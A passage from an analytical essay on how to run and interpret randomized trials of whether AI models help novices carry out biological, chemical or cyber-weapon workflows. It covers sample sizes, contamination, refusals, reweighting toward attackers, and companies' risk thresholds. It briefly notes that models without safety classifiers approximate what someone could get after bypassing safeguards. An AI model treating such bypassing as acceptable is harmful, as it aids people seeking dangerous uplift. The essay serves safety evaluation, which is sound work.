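If AI raises a participant's success rate on each of six statements from 60% to 75%, her chance of getting all six right rises from 0.6⁶ = 5% to 0.75⁶ = 18%. A gain of a quarter on each statement therefore more than triples the score. The gain in knowledge is still real, because participants with AI also did better on a measure that gave partial credit.

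Finishing a laboratory workflow is all-or-nothing as well, but some steps depend on skills that AI may not improve. Imagine a project with two steps that AI can explain and three that depend on practised hands. Novices succeed at each of the first two 40% of the time without AI and 80% with it, and at each of the other three half the time either way. Their chances of finishing are

0.40² × 0.50³ = 2% without AI, and 0.80² × 0.50³ = 8% with it.

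AI has quadrupled the chance of finishing a computer task, but a gain that is obvious there could be hard to detect in a lab trial. With 77 people in each group, a fourfold gain would mean about six successes against one or two. Hong and colleagues' confidence interval makes a fourfold gain on their own workflow unlikely, but it does not rule out a twofold one.

### A trial with no internet-only group

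Some developers ask whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial from late 2026 in which ten novices used Beam, an open-weight model the company was about to release, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Each novice had five hours to write a plan, using only the assigned model for information. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria.

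The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Either Kimi K3 is occasionally much more helpful, or the most able participant happened to be assigned to it.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure that help directly, but its scores do set an upper limit. If nobody can score below zero, the average benefit in each group can't be larger than the group's average score, which was 6.6 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam. This limit applies to people who have only the model and five hours. Someone who could also search the internet for several weeks might get more out of either model.

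### Keeping AI out of the control group

Search engines that show AI-written answers can accidentally contaminate the control group, which shrinks any estimated benefit. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers, along with chatbot websites, on the network and on the laptops they lent to participants. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search tab that leaves out AI answers, which works only if people remember to use it. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the control group who used generative AI, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens.

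Strictly blocking AI for the control group also changes the baseline. A control group on a filtered internet shows what people could do before search engines included AI. A developer who wants to know what one more model would add needs a control group that can use the AI already available, and that comparison will usually show a smaller benefit.

Short trials make it easier to prevent participants from using chatbots outside the laboratory. Participants in OpenAI's trial finished in a single supervised session, whereas those in Hong and colleagues' trial went home every day for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues banned study outside the laboratory, but four of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI in the exit survey. If those four had received the full benefit of AI, the estimated effect would be about 5% too small. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but others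 may have broken the rule without reporting it.

Zhang's platform recorded all AI use on the platform itself but could not detect someone using a chatbot on their phone. Zhang and colleagues argue that most people doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour regardless of their results.

Participants can also talk to each other, and if tips from AI reach the control group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Hong and colleagues put the groups in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging, and the Los Alamos pilot kept every participant apart. Conversation within a group makes the usual confidence interval too narrow, because participants' results are no longer independent. If one person in the AI room solves a step and tells five others, all six successes depend on one discovery. Separate rooms also carry a small risk, because a better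 incubator in one room would look like an effect of AI.

### Effort, training and refusals

Participants know whether they have AI, and this may affect how hard they try. In Zhang's study, people could stop when they felt they had made no progress since their last half-hourly checkpoint. The study would overstate AI's benefit if control participants became discouraged and gave up sooner, and understate it if they worked harder to prove they could manage without AI. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus for completing the study, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is somewhat reassuring. Reflection could hide which model each participant had, but no trial can hide whether someone has a chatbot.

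Uneven pay biases the estimated effect of AI only if people with AI and people without it are paid differently, and it then favours the better-paid group. Zhang and colleagues paid coding participants $50 an hour and the others $28, but the rate depended on the type of task, not on access to AI. This difference makes it harder to compare gains on coding problems with gains on written questions.

Training in prompting can raise or lower the estimated benefit of AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI before assigning the groups, so the course can't explain a difference between them. If only the AI group had taken it, any benefit from its general research advice would have been attributed to AI. But four hours may be too little, since about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the course had covered this feature. If skill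 at prompting matters, a trial with unpractised users understates what practised users could gain.

Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used AI more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), which they took as evidence against a simple link between more AI use and better results. But participants chose how much to use AI, and someone whose cells keep dying would have more questions to ask. Heavy use may therefore be a sign of difficulty with the task, which would hide a benefit from AI. Randomly giving some of the AI group extra training would be a better test.

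Refusals make the estimated benefit smaller than it would be with a model that answers everything. In RAND's trial, one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that teams went back to searching the web. In OpenAI's trial, a simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Their estimate is therefore closer to what someone could do after getting past such safeguards, while a trial with ordinary refusals is more relevant to the models the public uses.

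Zhang and colleagues kept ordinary safeguards in place and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. This figure comes largely from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it could miss people who ran into refusals and didn't mention them. The same analysis applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of control participants, who had no model that could refuse. Unless the label covers something broader, this accidental negative control suggests that the automated reading was unreliable.

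### Dropout and grading

In Hong's trial, 13 people with AI and 12 without it left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers kept all 25 in the main analysis and treated them as not having completed the study. This usually makes the groups look more alike, because AI can't help people who are absent. The gap in cell culture was 13.5 percentage points among everyone and about 17 points among those who attended enough sessions. Only the second figure was statistically significant, but it could reflect selection bias, because having AI may have affected who stayed.

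Dropout can bias the estimate either way, depending on which group loses its weakest members. Reflection excluded one person who did not finish. Each group had only ten people, and one person scored most of their group's points, so excluding even one person could have changed the result.

Graders may guess who had AI even when nobody tells them. In OpenAI's trial, answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. OpenAI suggests this may explain part of the gain in completeness, because people with only the internet don't always write down every detail they find. In Zhang's study, responses averaged 92 words with AI and 41 without it. Graders who like thorough, well-organised text will exaggerate AI's benefit, while those who distrust text that looks machine-written will understate it.

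Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the scoring ignores style. Laboratory instruments can do the same for practical work. Hong's participants handed in their samples under code names, and two couriers shuffled the two groups' samples together before other staff measured them. The researchers lowered one pass mark after the trial ended, but they did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

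## What an uplift trial can tell a safety decision

A trial with blind grading and a well-isolated control group can still be too small to detect a dangerous benefit. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether the result applies to real attackers and how much evidence of danger should be enough to act on.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 5% of novices can finish a dangerous workflow with the internet alone, and the developer wants to know whether AI raises this to 10%. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI, each group needs about

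n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. Here z₁ reflects how strict the significance test is (1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% level). The number z₂ reflects the trial's power, which is the chance that it gives a significant result if the effect is real (0.84 for 80% power). The calculation is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% would take about 1,470, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

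A trial the size of Hong and colleagues', with about 77 people in each group, has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. It has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by measuring progress as well as completion. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends splitting the work into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. But an attacker has to complete the whole sequence, and people who do well on separate segments, with fresh materials for each, may rarely manage that.

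### What a null result leaves open

The gap between groups can be large even when a trial reports "no significant difference", which means only that chance could plausibly explain the gap. Hong and colleagues' confidence interval, for example, included a doubling of the success rate. Even a result of no successes can be weak reassurance. If none of 20 people with AI succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

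Researchers who want to show that AI gives little help need a test designed for that purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible, then check whether the confidence interval stays within that limit. In a safety trial, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose AI has no effect, 5% of people succeed in either group, and the largest tolerable rise is 5 percentage points. About 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance that the interval stays below the limit.

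A Bayesian analysis instead combines the data with a starting assumption, called a prior, and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. The range from Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model implies roughly a one-in-seven chance that AI at least doubles the success rate on a typical task.

The same approach works for the trial's core tasks, which four people finished with AI and five without it. If we assume that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that AI at least doubled the rate is about 7%. With so few successes, a different prior could change that figure noticeably. It is still more useful than "not significant", because a developer can weigh a 7% chance against the harm that would follow.

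### People who would never volunteer

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, so they have to decide which of an attacker's traits matter and find volunteers who share them. Real attackers may have more skill, time or determination than the volunteers, or may work in a team.

Determination can change the result a great deal. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the person gives up with probability g. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eventually succeeding is

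p / [p + g(1 − p)].

The table shows what happens when AI raises p from 1% to 2%.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, a half-hearted volunteer | 2% | 4% |
| 1%, a determined attacker | 50% | 67% |

AI adds 2 percentage points to the volunteer's chance of success and 17 to the attacker's. It doubles the volunteer's chance but raises the attacker's by only a third, so neither the difference nor the ratio carries over from one to the other. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and may run out of materials or get caught, but the example shows why a trial that ends after a few attempts can mislead.

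The Los Alamos researchers suggest a rule of thumb that the group with AI should have about 1/g people, where g is the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If g is 1%, that means at least 100 people, which is too few to detect rare successes reliably. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 100 will produce at least one success only 63% of the time, and it takes about 300 people to reach 95%. A single success with AI also wouldn't show that the person needed AI.

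If the trial includes some people who resemble attackers, researchers can give them more weight by using the attackers' shares instead of the trial's in the earlier weighted average. Types are defined by the traits that change AI's effect. If type k makes up a share a(k) of attackers and b(k) of the trial's participants, each participant of that type gets a weight of a(k)/b(k).

Suppose 10% of a trial's participants are persistent, compared with 80% of attackers, and AI adds 15 percentage points for persistent people and 2 for everyone else. The trial's average effect is 3.3 points, but the effect on attackers would be 12.4. Reweighting the participants to match the attackers corrects for this difference, but it makes the estimate much less precise because each persistent participant counts eight times as much as before. A reweighted group of 100 gives about the same precision as 16 equally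 weighted people.

Reweighting fails when b(k) is zero. If nobody in the trial shared some attacker trait that changes AI's effect, researchers can't estimate the effect on people with that trait from the data, and a larger trial with the same recruitment wouldn't help. For example, a trial in which everyone works alone can't show what AI does for a team. Reweighting also requires researchers to measure the relevant traits and know how common they are among attackers, which may be impossible for a group so small and secretive.

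*STREAM* recommends asking participants about their education, background in biology and experience with AI, which at least lets analysts reweight the results by those traits. It also suggests paying bonuses to imitate an attacker's motivation. The Los Alamos researchers are warier of pay, because it could attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the experiment differently.

The choice of task also limits what a trial can show. A trial usually tests one route to a weapon, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

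### When the model changes

Trials take weeks or months, so developers may replace the model before the results appear or change it while the trial is running. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone with AI gets the update at the same point in their work, the comparison can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Developers could prevent mid-trial changes by keeping a fixed version available to researchers until the trial ends.

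People's skill at using AI changes as well. Another interviewee distinguished how well people use AI today from how well they would use the same model after several years of practice. A trial measures how well they use it today, but a decision to release a model, especially one that anyone can download, depends on both.

If a trial finds that a model helps novices a lot, a more capable successor with similar safeguards will probably help them at least as much. A finding of little help is much weaker evidence about the successor, so it loses more of its value when a more capable model is released.

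The Los Alamos researchers propose running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into automated tests for each new model. This would be far cheaper than repeating the trials. But the test scores could become worse at predicting human success over time. For instance, once models give nearly perfect written instructions, further improvements may add little for someone whose hands are unsteady. Researchers would need to run new trials occasionally to check whether the scores still predict human success.

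### Should an uplift study test a hypothesis?

The Los Alamos report argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing do not make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It recommends recording in detail what participants do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and treating observations of how they use AI as a main result.

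This approach can produce findings that a success rate doesn't capture. The researchers noticed that the model's long answers slowed people down, and that people often got confused when applying its advice to a particular piece of equipment. They suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such observations may also stay useful longer than an estimate of one model's average effect on volunteers who don't resemble attackers.

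*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite view and recommends that researchers register their outcomes and analysis in advance, calculate the sample size they need, and report every effect size with its uncertainty. For new claims about AI's effects, it sets a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

Planning matters because a detailed study offers many chances to find what one is looking for. If researchers record 20 independent outcomes and AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. A developer hoping for reassurance could likewise emphasise the outcomes that show no difference. Committing to a main outcome beforehand prevents both problems, and stating the trial's power helps readers avoid mistaking a small trial's null result for evidence of safety.

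Few existing studies could meet this standard. The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better information is available. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 level with 80% power takes about 330 to 590 people in total, whereas the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110. Testing whether AI helps one subgroup more than another takes about four times as many. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet the requirements and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

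The strict threshold is also questionable for safety trials. It makes false claims of an effect less common, but it makes real effects easier to miss. With 430 people in each group, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% falls from 80% to about 50%. Getting back to 80% would take about 730 people in each group. That trade-off may be sensible for a study of office productivity, but missing a real effect is more serious when the effect is help with a biological weapon.

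*STREAM* is mainly about reporting. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of a model alone, and an appendix adds provisional advice on uplift studies. Under that advice, researchers should explain how they chose the task and the participants, what training and which models people had, how they prevented contamination, and what the study had enough power to show. When details could help an attacker, *STREAM* recommends that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Current practice often falls well short of these recommendations. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or planned an attack.

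The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from the data than about what data to collect. The guidelines also call for screen recordings, chat logs and interviews, and the Los Alamos researchers want objective measurements and much larger studies. Their point about variation between people is a good reason not to base a conclusion on ten participants, but a weaker reason to give up on testing, because random assignment and larger samples are meant to deal with that variation.

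The Los Alamos report assumes that regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. That is only partly true, because several companies have set thresholds at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards.

### How companies use the evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its thresholds by uplift. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that the developer of such a model give a strong argument that it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

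The version in effect from July 2026 does not specify which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, which Anthropic says it can't yet do in advance. This lets the company combine a trial with other evidence, but "significantly" has no numerical definition, so two reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same confidence interval. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

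Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was more rigid than the February 2026 version. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original linked capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

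Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could become dangerous, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches them. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which Google can adjust if progress speeds up. One reason for caution is that outsiders may put more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google put into testing it.

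When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but small increases can add up over several. Suppose each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by 1 percentage point, taking it from 5% to 10%. Detecting the first increase would take more than 8,000 people in each group, so five separate trials could each fail to detect an increase while the success rate doubled. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing the newest models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the total increase.

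*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, comes closest to a statistical rule. Under its framework, uplift is "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. In the test, participants planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used a language model from the start, and others planned with a search engine on one day and revised their plans with the model on another. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. Some plans made with the model's help received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

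The comparison of plans before and after revision cannot separate the model's effect from what people would have gained from a second day's work, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Comparing people who had the model from the start with people who had only a search engine avoids this problem. Testing four kinds of weapon for two kinds of uplift also requires a correction for multiple tests, because eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive.

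The study's eligibility rules show how hard it can be to apply one company's trial to another's threshold. For chemical attacks, participants needed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but no degree in it. A chemistry graduate fits Anthropic's description of people with basic technical backgrounds but could not have taken part. If AI helps such graduates more than it helps students, reweighting the participants' results cannot show it.

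A rule that counts uplift only if it is statistically significant also makes a small trial easier for a model to pass than a large one. Unless the rule sets a minimum level of power, a developer can avoid finding material uplift by recruiting too few people.

OpenAI has taken precautions before establishing that a model had reached a danger threshold, though in cybersecurity and without an uplift trial. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cybersecurity as one of three areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm. In August 2026, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It tightened security, monitored the model's use and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,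 2026).

### Missed dangers and false alarms

How much evidence a developer should require depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model provides serious uplift. Let M be the cost of releasing it without a precaution if it does, and F the cost of taking the precaution if it doesn't. The precaution is worth taking when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means when

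P > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when P exceeds 50%. If missing the danger is 20 times as bad, it should act when P exceeds about 5%. If serious uplift means, for example, at least doubling the success rate on Hong and colleagues' core tasks, the 7% probability calculated above would justify the precaution if missing the danger were 20 times as bad, but not if it were 10 times.

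Nobody knows these losses precisely, but the formula shows why one standard of proof can't suit every precaution. Extra monitoring does little harm, so a small probability of danger can justify it. Withholding a model from everyone also denies it to doctors, biologists and people who defend against attacks, so justifying that takes stronger evidence. Publishing a model's weights raises M because it can't be undone.

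A fixed rule for acting on a trial's result can largely settle the decision before the trial starts. With 77 people in each group and a success rate near 5%, a trial usually can't rule out that a model doubles the success rate, even if the model gives no help. If the developer must rule out a doubling before release, nearly every model will be held back, but if someone must prove a doubling before the developer adds safeguards, nearly every model will be released without them.

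*STREAM* asks developers to report which benchmark scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores. Reporting the same for an uplift trial's results would show whether any likely result could change the decision. If none could, the developer should enlarge the trial or choose a different source of evidence. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, since a weak study can lead to false confidence or needless restrictions.
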